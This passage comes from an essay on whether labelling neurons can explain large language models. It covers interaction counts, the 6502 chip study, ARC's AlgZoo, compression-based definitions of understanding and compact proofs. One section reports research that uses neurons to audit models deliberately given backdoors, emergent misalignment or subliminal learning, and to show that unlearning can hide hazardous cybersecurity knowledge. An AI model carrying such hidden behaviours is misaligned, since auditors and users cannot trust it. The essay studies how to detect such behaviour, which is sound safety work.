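|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 64 × 25,600 | 1.6 million |
| Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | 63 × 25,600 × 25,600 | 41 billion |
| Pairs of neurons in any two different layers | 2,016 × 25,600 × 25,600 | 1.3 trillion |

The last row matters because every later layer receives what a neuron adds, so a neuron in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 60. With 64 layers, there are 2,016 pairs of layers between which this can happen.

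A person who read one label every ten seconds would need about 4,600 hours to read them all, or a little over two years of full-time work. Going through every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, at one second per pair, would take 1,300 years without a break. That still leaves out groups of three or more neurons and the model's 4,096 attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

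The count proves that nobody could study the interactions one by one, and that a complete set of labels would cover only a small part of what there is to list. It doesn't prove that the model is beyond understanding, because the interactions are not 1.3 trillion separate facts. The direct connection between two neurons depends on how well the output vector d of the earlier one lines up with the input weights w of the later one:

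strength of connection = d · w

A gated neuron has two lists of input weights, so each pair has two such strengths. Three lists of 5,120 numbers per neuron determine all of these strengths. That is about 25 billion numbers in total, which is still a lot, but only about one-fiftieth of the number of pairs.

Most pairs of neurons probably have little to do with each other. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Trained weights are not random, but there isn't room for every neuron to connect strongly to every other. But we can't ignore the weak connections. If 1,300 neurons each have a connection of this size to a later neuron, with random signs and equal activations, their combined effect is typically about half that of one perfectly aligned neuron.

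Only some neurons matter on any one token, and this reduces the number of pairs faster than the number of neurons. If a fifth of the model's neurons mattered on a given token, a twenty-fifth of the adjacent pairs would remain, or about 1.7 billion. At 7.8 per cent, the share of expert neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept in a different Qwen model, about 250 million would remain. Judging by what inneratom-ai found in smaller Qwen3 models, a fifth is probably closer for a dense model like this one.

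Single behaviours are much more manageable. The hundred or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found in the subject-verb circuit form only about 4,950 pairs, which researchers or software can check. But subject-verb agreement is one of a vast number of things the model does, and other tasks use other neurons. Whether the same approach could ever cover the whole model depends on how many circuits there are and how much they overlap.

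A system with many interacting parts can sometimes be explained simply. A litre of air contains more than 10²² colliding molecules, yet physicists can calculate its pressure from its temperature and density. This works because the molecules are nearly interchangeable, so only averages matter. A neuron for Colorado and a neuron for the Titanic are not interchangeable, and a description that averaged over them would lose what makes the model useful. The number of neurons therefore makes the sceptical argument plausible, but whether their labels together explain the model depends on how the interactions between neurons are organised.

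### A chip with every transistor recorded

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested methods for understanding complicated systems on a machine that people already understand. The machine was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a cheaper version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip in detail and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny electrical switches) and record every one at every moment. No neuroscientist has data this good about a brain. The chip's "behaviour" was running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

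They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. First they disabled one transistor at a time to see which games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as the circuits that add numbers, and one game happens to rely on an operation that another does not. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were specialised for Donkey Kong.

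Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked something on the screen, as neuroscientists look for brain cells that respond to edges or faces. The activity of a few transistors closely matched the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical method that reduces thousands of signals to a few shared patterns found traces of the chip's clock and of the signal that controls reading and writing memory, but someone who didn't already know about these parts of the design would have had trouble saying what the patterns meant.

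More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it. Engineers explain the 6502 in levels. Transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and small memory cells, these carry out instructions, and a long list of instructions makes up a game. The standard methods tested for a direct relation between transistors and games, so they revealed real regularities but not the levels in between or the chip's design.

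The label "lets current through when its control voltage is high" is correct for essentially every transistor in the chip. These labels and the wiring diagram are enough to simulate the chip exactly, yet someone could run the simulation for years without learning what an adder is. Correct labels for every part can therefore let us predict a system by running a copy of it without helping us understand it.

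Labels are more useful for neurons in a language model than for transistors. A transistor's label has nothing to do with the game, but the label of a neuron that pushes towards "John" is in the same terms as the behaviour we want to explain. Interpretability researchers can also choose their own inputs and trace a signal from neuron to neuron, which goes well beyond the methods in the chip study. The study is best read as a warning about ablation. If a model fails at a task when researchers remove a neuron, the neuron may be specific to the task, or it may do something general that the task requires. Engineers understand the 6502 very well at the level of its design, so it is not an example of a system too complicated to understand.

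### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Unlike microprocessors, language models have internal workings that nobody designed, so there may be no neat set of levels to discover. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) offers a test on trained networks small enough to print on a page. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and learned simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The largest of these networks that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to fully understand the next one to which it devoted serious effort, which has 432.

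The answer depends on what counts as understanding. ARC uses an unusually precise definition, in which an explanation of a model is an estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its structure. ARC wants to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights instead of running it on thousands of random examples and counting the mistakes, much as an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will hold without driving lorries over it.

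The simplest worked example in ARC's *AlgZoo* has ten parameters and two neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller. ARC wrote down a version that always gets the right answer. After the first number, its neurons are

neuron 1 = max(0, x₀), neuron 2 = max(0, −x₀)

and after the second number they become

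neuron 1 = max(0, x₁ − x₀), neuron 2 = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and the score for the second position is neuron 2 minus neuron 1. If the numbers are 3 and 5, neurons 1 and 2 have values of 3 and 0 after the first number, then 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

Here the labels do explain the whole model. One neuron holds how much the second number exceeds the first, the other holds how much the first exceeds the second, and the answer follows directly from these two values.

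The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. The difference between its two scores is always of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line where x₀ and x₁ are equal, and there a₀ and a₁ need to be almost identical. They agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge between the true dividing line and its own, and ARC could calculate the size of the wedge:

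error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This matches the network's error rate on random inputs. Sampling would take tens of thousands of examples to produce a figure this precise.

ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting to decide whether this amounts to full understanding. The method adds up, in bits, the surprise of every fact that had to be looked up because the explanation could not predict it. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

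- ARC checked whether each of the ten parameters was positive or negative, and whether each of four weights was larger or smaller than 1. This costs 14 bits.
- It checked which of a₀ and a₁ was larger in each of four regions, for another 4 bits.
- It checked that they were almost equal in the other two regions. A match to one part in 2,048 is as surprising as 11 heads in a row, so this costs about 22 bits.

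The total is about 40 bits. Any part of the network's accuracy that the explanation failed to predict would add to the total, but here the explanation predicted almost all of it. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. Training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get so few errors, so 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

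The rule prevents a long list of special cases from counting as an explanation. ARC understood the ten-parameter network by checking its regions one at a time, which it admits was "brute force". The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a list of them all would soon take more bits than the weights. Under the rule, an explanation longer than the network doesn't count, even if every line of it is true. Neither would a million neuron labels if they used more bits than they saved.

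Even for a network with 32 parameters, ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the weights so that one argument could cover several cases. It could then estimate the network's 98.5 per cent accuracy about as efficiently as random sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as a full understanding, but it learned enough to build an improved version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and finds the second-largest 95.3 per cent of the time. The limits of labels are clearest here because ARC could label some of the neurons almost exactly. Neuron 2 computes the largest positive number before the current one, and neuron 4 computes how far the current number exceeds it. Neuron 1 computes the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number, and subtracts the newest number. Features like this are useful because when the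 number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that does the task with 99 per cent accuracy.

But ARC couldn't turn these labels into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It had worked out only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC's own version of the network does the task, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in that version, so it hadn't shown that the trained network works the same way. The labels were also approximate, and their errors mattered more as the neurons became more complicated.

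One reader of the post found a simple formula that closely fits the activations of four neurons, three of which ARC had already studied, but called it "far from a complete explanation by your standards". Another reported that ablating almost any part of the network badly damaged its accuracy.

ARC would accept less than full understanding here. It has challenged others to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match because its typical error with 10,000 random lists is only about 0.2 percentage points. ARC thinks that even matching sampling on most of its larger networks would be "a major research breakthrough". It cares about such estimates partly because they could reveal failures so rare that sampling would never find them.

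These results are strong evidence, at least by ARC's standard, that labels don't automatically lead to a complete explanation, but they are weaker evidence about large language models. A network with 16 neurons has to use all of them for everything, while a large model can leave most of its neurons nearly inactive on any one token. The 432-parameter network also reapplies the same weights at each step and has no residual stream, and Cammarata found that architecture strongly affects how readable neurons are. ARC replies that language models can easily do the tasks in the collection, so understanding these networks fully is "practically a prerequisite" for doing the same with a language model. That seems right if the goal is to understand everything, but it is less convincing if the goal is to understand only the parts that matter most, since those could be simpler than a densely connected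 toy network.

### The reactions to Cammarata's essay

Hilton also responded to Cammarata's essay in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate could both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Cammarata was counting neurons that make sense one at a time. Under ARC's definition, a network in which every neuron makes sense may still not be understood if nobody can deduce how well it performs. In Qwen3-32B, 0.01 per cent of the neurons would be 164, not many more than Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement in a smaller model. But researchers have no agreed unit for understanding,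 so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement of how far the field still has to go.

Potts, who had dismissed the essay as a hunch, also said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. That reaction makes sense if the main obstacle was always the number of interactions, because better labels would remove only a smaller obstacle.

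Cammarata agrees with part of this. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, does not regard the findings as a full solution, and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He and Hilton therefore disagree less about what researchers have achieved than about how encouraging it is. If neurons are the right parts, researchers can study their interactions without first training another network to find the parts. Cammarata thinks this makes progress much more likely.

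All these reactions came before the November experiments, which largely answered Potts's complaint about evidence, at least for strong activations in one model. The experiments did less to answer the argument about interactions. Tigges and colleagues took some of the wiring around each neuron into account, but they described the neurons one at a time, and the argument is meant to hold even if every such description is accurate.

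### Neurons can be useful without a full explanation

Another reply to the sceptics is that people rarely need to understand all of a system to use what they know about part of it. Kästner and Crook give an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers also discovered that CLIP has neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Understanding this small part of the network was enough to explain the mistake and predict similar ones easily.

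Shone and Dunlap tested this idea on several AI safety problems, using open-weight language models. Most tools for such problems need their own training. A classifier, for instance, learns from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Shone and Dunlap wanted to know how well neurons work without extra training or labels. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words that the J-lens finds in the neurons' outputs.

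The first task was to detect harmful text. For example, if a neuron responds to discussions of weapons, its high activation can be used to flag a text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for text similar to a description of the harm, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect this if the neurons' labels are informative but incomplete, because a classifier can learn to combine many weak signals that no single neuron captures. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has collected examples of the harm yet.

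Neurons did better at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. Since a neuron already adds a fixed vector, researchers can add more of it, whether or not the prompt would have activated the neuron. If the output vector is (0, 3), for example, adding twice that amount to a stream of (2, 1) gives (2, 7). Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. This worked even though steering depends on how the added vector interacts with all the later layers, and nobody worked out in advance what each layer would do with it. The experimenters only needed the overall effect to be predictable.

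They also looked for hidden behaviours in models that had gone through finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original version and looked for the ones behind the new behaviour. They tried this on three kinds of models that researchers had deliberately given a problem:

- models with a backdoor, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt;
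- models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely;
- models that went through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait.

The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that work from the weights. This was possible partly because finetuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in the original training, so a label from the original model could still be informative about the finetuned one.

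In a separate case study, Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped to show this. Testing only the model's answers could have given false reassurance.

None of these successes required an account of the whole model, so they do not refute the argument about interactions, but they do show that such an account is unnecessary for some important purposes. The search for hidden behaviours was the most favourable case, because the original model was available for comparison and any difference must have come from finetuning. If a model acquired a behaviour in its original training, there is no earlier trained version to compare it with. An auditor can still search the neurons for signs of deception or sabotage, and may find some.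 But an auditor who finds none can conclude that the model has no hidden behaviours only by also knowing that no combination of innocent-looking neurons could produce one.

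## In what sense is understanding a form of compression?

The sceptics' third claim is that understanding a model means having one short description that predicts everything it does. An auditor with such a description would not need to check combinations of neurons one at a time. The idea is older than today's language models. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, quote the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression". Their main example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. To test the claim, we need to measure a description's length and penalise its errors.

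### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) applies this measure to explanations. If an AI model matches some source of data perfectly, a completely faithful explanation of the model also describes the source, so the explanation can't be shorter than the source's Kolmogorov complexity.

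Kolmogorov complexity is hard to use directly. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every object, and real explanations are rarely completely faithful. Researchers therefore use the minimum description length principle, which compares explanations that somebody has actually written down. It scores each one with a two-part code:

description length = L(explanation) + L(behaviour given the explanation)

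L(explanation) is the length of the explanation in bits. L(behaviour given the explanation) is the length of the corrections, meaning everything else a person would need to reproduce the behaviour exactly. An explanation compresses the behaviour if these two lengths add up to less than the length of a full listing of the behaviour.

Some explanations give probabilities instead of definite answers. If an explanation gave probability p to the outcome that occurs, correcting it takes −log₂ p bits. That is one bit when p is 1/2 and about ten bits when p is 1/1,000. ARC's surprise accounting measures surprise this way.

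### Addition modulo 113

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 give 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to record, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. One line in the programming language Python can replace the table:

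def f(a, b): return (a + b) % 113

The line has 33 characters, which take 264 bits at 8 bits each. It needs no corrections, so the description is about 0.3 per cent as long as the table.

| Explanation | Cost of stating it | Cost of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87,000 | 87,000 |
| Add the numbers | 200 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Add and take the remainder | 264 | 0 | 264 |
| Add and take the remainder, but the network breaks the rule on 1% of questions | 264 | 2,600 | 2,900 |

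Because corrections count towards the total length, an explanation can't be rated best merely by leaving things out. Dropping the remainder from the rule saves eight characters, or 64 bits. But plain addition gives an impossible answer, 113 or more, to 6,328 of the questions, and listing the right answers to those takes about 43,000 bits. An empty explanation is the shortest, but it requires listing the whole table.

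Now suppose the network breaks the full rule on 1 per cent of questions, scattered at random. Listing each of these 128 exceptions takes about 13.6 bits for the question and 6.8 bits for the network's answer, or about 2,600 bits in all. The full description is now about eleven times as long, but it is still only about 3 per cent as long as the table, so the rule remains a very good, though incomplete, explanation.

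If the exceptions have a pattern, finding it shortens the description. For example, a network that answers 0 whenever the first number is 7 breaks the rule on 112 questions. Listing them would take about 2,300 bits, but "if a == 7: return 0" takes 152 bits.

The rule describes the network's answers but not how the network finds them. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which language models that do modular addition represent numbers with periodic waves. Nobody could guess this from the rule. To explain the mechanism, researchers have to compress what happens inside the network as well as its answers.

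### Scoring sparse autoencoders in bits

Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to use few active features. Taken to the extreme, this favours an autoencoder that is just a list of examples, with a separate feature for every possible text and only one active at a time. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed instead choosing the autoencoder that gives the shortest description.

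They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. For each token, the sender says which features are active and how strongly. The friend also needs the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into activations. The sender transmits it only once, so over a large dataset its cost becomes negligible, which leaves roughly

bits per token = active features × (bits per activation + log₂ of the number of features in the list)

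An autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, had about 65 active features per token out of 25,000. At 7 bits per activation, describing them takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the residual stream directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. For the extreme autoencoder, with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits, although its own formula gives about 2,006 (7 + 1,999). The ordinary autoencoder gives the shortest description either way. The extreme one would also need a decoder with more entries than anyone could store, and neither figure includes the decoder's size.

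These figures make the ordinary autoencoder look better than it is, because it reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations and the figures leave out the corrections needed to reproduce the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, by comparing only autoencoders with the same error. Autoencoders with short lists and many active features learned small fragments of digits, while those with long lists and few active features learned nearly whole digits, much like copies of the training images. The shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. This is encouraging, because nobody had built strokes into the autoencoders. But we already know that handwriting can be usefully divided into strokes, and we don't know the right parts for a language model.

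Description length also helps to judge feature splitting, in which an autoencoder with more features divides one feature into many narrow ones. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other. Recording which are active takes 0.938 bits per token. The autoencoder could instead have one feature for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The average number of active features would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, so the split would score better on sparsity, but the description length would rise to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occurred together on 9 per cent of tokens, the split would shorten the description to 0.598 bits and be worthwhile.

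Researchers have since applied the same idea to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components of its weights that minimise the description length of its behaviour on each input. The components should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and the network should need few of them for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presents a different method for finding components with the same properties. Weights determine how neurons affect each other, so this work addresses interactions more directly than a list of features does.

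Fel and colleagues returned to activations, this time in the vision model DINOv3. They counted the bits needed to specify which features are active, how strong they are, and what they fail to reproduce, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the list of features. The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. Features that captured about 80 per cent of the variance in DINOv3's activations were good enough for classifying images, but estimating depth needed about 90 per cent.

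Fel and colleagues also grouped features into blocks that switch on together. If 10 out of 1,000 blocks are active and each contains three features, naming the active blocks takes about 78 bits. Naming 30 single features out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. Larger blocks need more numbers to describe the activity inside each one, which limits the saving. Blocks of two to four features gave the shortest descriptions, and these were shorter than an ordinary sparse autoencoder's at every list size and level of sparsity they tried.

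InceptionV1 has separate curve neurons for different orientations, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers them all, with the angles arranged around a loop. The neurons' labels are still correct, but one description of the block can replace the separate descriptions of the neurons. Neurons can therefore be readable without being the parts that give the shortest explanation.

### Rewriting a network as simpler parts

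Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the two-part code to explanations of a whole network. L(explanation) measures how complex the explanation is, and the corrections measure how unfaithful it is. Researchers have the exact weights and can check faithfulness directly, so Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. They apply the minimum to each part separately, so a rule that only gets the final answers right, like the one for modular addition, doesn't qualify as an explanation of the mechanism.

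Their method, compressive refinement, rewrites a network as an arrangement of simpler parts that computes exactly or nearly the same thing and takes fewer bits to describe. Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection in the wiring diagram.

| Arrangement | Weights | Wiring | Total bits |
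|---|---|---|---|
| Every input connects to every score | 2,048 | 48 | 2,096 |
| The animal and colour scores draw on a shared stage | 1,664 | 160 | 1,824 |
| Only the animal scores draw on that stage | 1,600 | 144 | 1,744 |

Here the shortest description is also the easiest to understand, because it lets us study colour without considering animals. But a shorter description could also have parts that match no concept people have. Gauderis and colleagues accept this, and say that a refinement improves an explanation only if it shortens the description by more than it increases the difficulty of interpretation. They prove that every refinement that shortens the description passes this test if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. The difficulty is then to find such a code, and nobody has one for a large language model. The paper offers a worked example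 but no experiments, so it makes the claim about compression more precise without giving much evidence for it.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the link between shortness and understanding on 151 small transformers, which they trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP, and so no neurons. They worked out how one of the networks does the task and confirmed that the others work the same way. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the head copies it to the output.

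They used this account to prove that each network has at least a certain accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and an argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. Where their account left something open, they had to assume the worst case for accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and tried 102 proof strategies with different amounts of understanding built in. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for three of these strategies.

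| Proof | Operations | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of how it works | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The middle proof is much shorter because a network that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, can be proved right on the rest. That made the calculation about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof lowered the guarantee far more because it relies on a description that is only approximately true, in which the attention pattern depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit this description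 better.

Shorter proofs therefore seem to need more understanding, and more faithful understanding seems to give better guarantees. The proofs also revealed a little about the networks. For instance, ignoring one path's dependence on the last number barely changed the guarantee, which showed that this dependence hardly matters. But Gross and colleagues say they learned nothing qualitatively new this way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it. This may be their best use, because a vague explanation would not support a short proof with a good guarantee.

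The method will be hard to extend to large models, because worst-case bounds on small errors build up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the actual errors in a deep network don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which ARC also asks for in *AlgZoo*.

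### The ZIP objection

Zipping the file that holds a network's weights makes it smaller without losing any information, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. This is a serious problem for the idea that understanding is compression. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online forum post, credits the objection to a user called jake_mendel.

One reader of the post guessed that ZIP saves space mainly because computers store weights in a wasteful format. If so, a file of similar random numbers should shrink by about as much, which would be easy to check. Another reader pointed out that ZIP misses patterns in what the weights do. For example, a two-by-two matrix with the entries 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588 rotates a vector by 54 degrees, so a single angle can replace the four numbers. ZIP therefore probably compresses networks badly, but neither reply shows that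 compressing them well would be enough to understand them.

A training script makes the objection stronger. Suppose a program of a few thousand characters generates the modular addition questions, sets up a network with fixed random numbers and trains it. Running the program again on the same hardware can reproduce every weight, so the program may be close to the shortest description of the network anyone could write. But reading it doesn't tell us how the trained network adds. Being short is therefore not enough to make a description an explanation, and people have proposed several extra requirements.

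The forum post suggests that the description should be locally decodable, which means that we can answer a question about one part of the network by looking at a small part of the compressed file. Ordinary ZIP files fail this test, but a reader noted that the method behind them is fairly easy to modify so that it passes. For example, we could compress the weights in small blocks, but these would explain no more than the original ZIP file.

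Ayonrinde and colleagues have a stricter version, called independent additivity, in which the explanation of several active features together must be the sum of the explanations of each one. But they acknowledge that a plain list of the model's activations also meets this condition, so the condition is useful only if the explanation must also be short. It applies to the features that make up an activation, not to what later layers compute from them. The neurons for praise and negation in the earlier example could each have a correct label and still combine in two different ways.

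Nina, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, argues in a post on LessWrong that a good description must be modular as well as compressed. Her example is minified JavaScript, code that a tool has shortened by removing spaces and meaningful names. It runs the same as the original but is much harder to read. Programmers accept longer code in exchange for sensible names and reusable functions. Dividing a description into readable parts therefore matters to anyone with a limited memory, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts are worth reading.

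Another proposal, that the description should let us answer new questions with little extra work, rules out more of the bad cases. A ZIP program would compress the modular addition table very well, because each row is the row above shifted by one place. But the ZIP file contains no answers for addition modulo 127, while the rule needs only one number changed. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with a stenographer who copies Brahe's records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but the stenographer does so using patterns in the notation, while Kepler uses patterns in the planets' motion, so only his version helps to predict where Venus will be next year.

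Anyone can answer new questions about a network from a ZIP file of its weights by unzipping it and running the network, but this takes a lot of computation. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, finding the accuracy this way takes 141 trillion operations, while the proof that uses the separate paths takes 34 million and guarantees a slightly lower accuracy. Starting from the training script takes even more computation, because somebody has to train the network before running it. Requiring that a description let researchers answer questions with little computation works better than requiring separate parts, and they can measure how much computation it takes. The weakness of this requirement is that the result depends on which questions they ask. For example, a description that gives a model's average accuracy with little computation may be useless for finding a backdoor.

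The remaining proposal is that the description should be short when written in terms people already have. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, says that one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. The person must be able to use the representation, so a ZIP file doesn't count. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof before an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers a few principles and can rebuild the rest of the proof from them.

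Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case from logic in which a shorter vocabulary makes reasoning harder. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives using only "not both", written ↑. But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and more complicated statements become much longer. Under the two-part code, the shorter vocabulary correctly scores worse for everyday reasoning, because it lengthens the arguments by more than it shortens the list of connectives. For someone studying logic itself, however, it was an important discovery that one connective is enough, so whether a description is good depends on what people want to do with it.

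It is hard to measure whether a description uses familiar terms, because people can learn new ones. An engineer can understand the four weights above from "rotation by 54 degrees", but someone else would first need to learn what a rotation matrix is. Familiar terms also matter less if a machine will use the explanation, which Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding allows.

The best of the proposed repairs is therefore to require that an explanation let us answer new questions with little effort, and that it be in familiar terms when people have to use it. So "understanding is compression" is too strong as a definition. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding. Someone who understands how a thing works can describe it more briefly, but a brief description may come from some other pattern. They also argue that people value very short explanations partly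 because these are easy to teach and to show to others. A system trained only to predict doesn't need to be easy to teach or show to others, so it can be accurate and still be very hard for people to follow.

### What philosophers say about unification

Philosophers of science debated a similar idea long before interpretability existed, but they counted laws instead of bits. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Roche and Sober summarise the theory in *Explanation = unification?* as saying that one law explains several others when it unifies them, meaning that it reduces the number of laws we must accept independently. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, accounts for the orbits of planets, the tides and falling objects, which would otherwise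 need separate laws.

Laws are hard to count, because anyone can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman therefore counted only laws that we have to accept independently. Philip Kitcher argued in 1976 that this didn't work, partly because it ruled out good explanations that use several laws together. Roche and Sober reply that changing one element of Friedman's theory meets Kitcher's objection, but they add a new criticism. Measuring description length instead of counting laws avoids the original problem, because joining two unrelated laws saves no bits.

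In Kitcher's own theory, a good set of explanations derives many facts by using a few patterns of argument again and again. Applying this to a neural network would mean looking for kinds of mechanism that recur. If a thousand neurons do the same job for different topics, one explanation with a blank for the topic could cover them all. A network with millions of neurons might then need only a modest number of explanations.

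Other philosophers think explanation is about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* covers Wesley Salmon's causal mechanical model alongside the theories of Friedman and Kitcher. A standard example is a flagpole and its shadow. If we know the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are equally short, but the height explains the shadow, not the reverse. Kitcher replied that patterns running from effects to causes would add to the list without explaining enough to justify including them, but critics doubt that this always gives the right answer.

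The same problem can arise in a neural network. A neuron's activation might predict the output only because both depend on an earlier neuron, just as some transistors in the 6502 chip tracked the brightness of a pixel that they had no direct role in setting. A description based on this neuron could be short and accurate on ordinary inputs but wrong about the cause. Researchers can find the mistake by ablating the neuron and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. Gauderis and colleagues point out that measuring faithfulness on such interventions tests an explanation's causal claims. If the behaviour that researchers want to compress includes the results of ablations, every wrong prediction about a cause makes the corrections longer.

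## Is a large model too complex for any short explanation?

If understanding is compression, and nobody can compress a large model much further, then no method can deliver understanding, not even an automated search. This is a problem for the sceptics, who give up on neurons mainly because large models are so complicated. Their position requires large models to be too complicated to explain part by part but simple enough to compress as a whole, and several writers doubt that both are true.

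### Short training code, long weights

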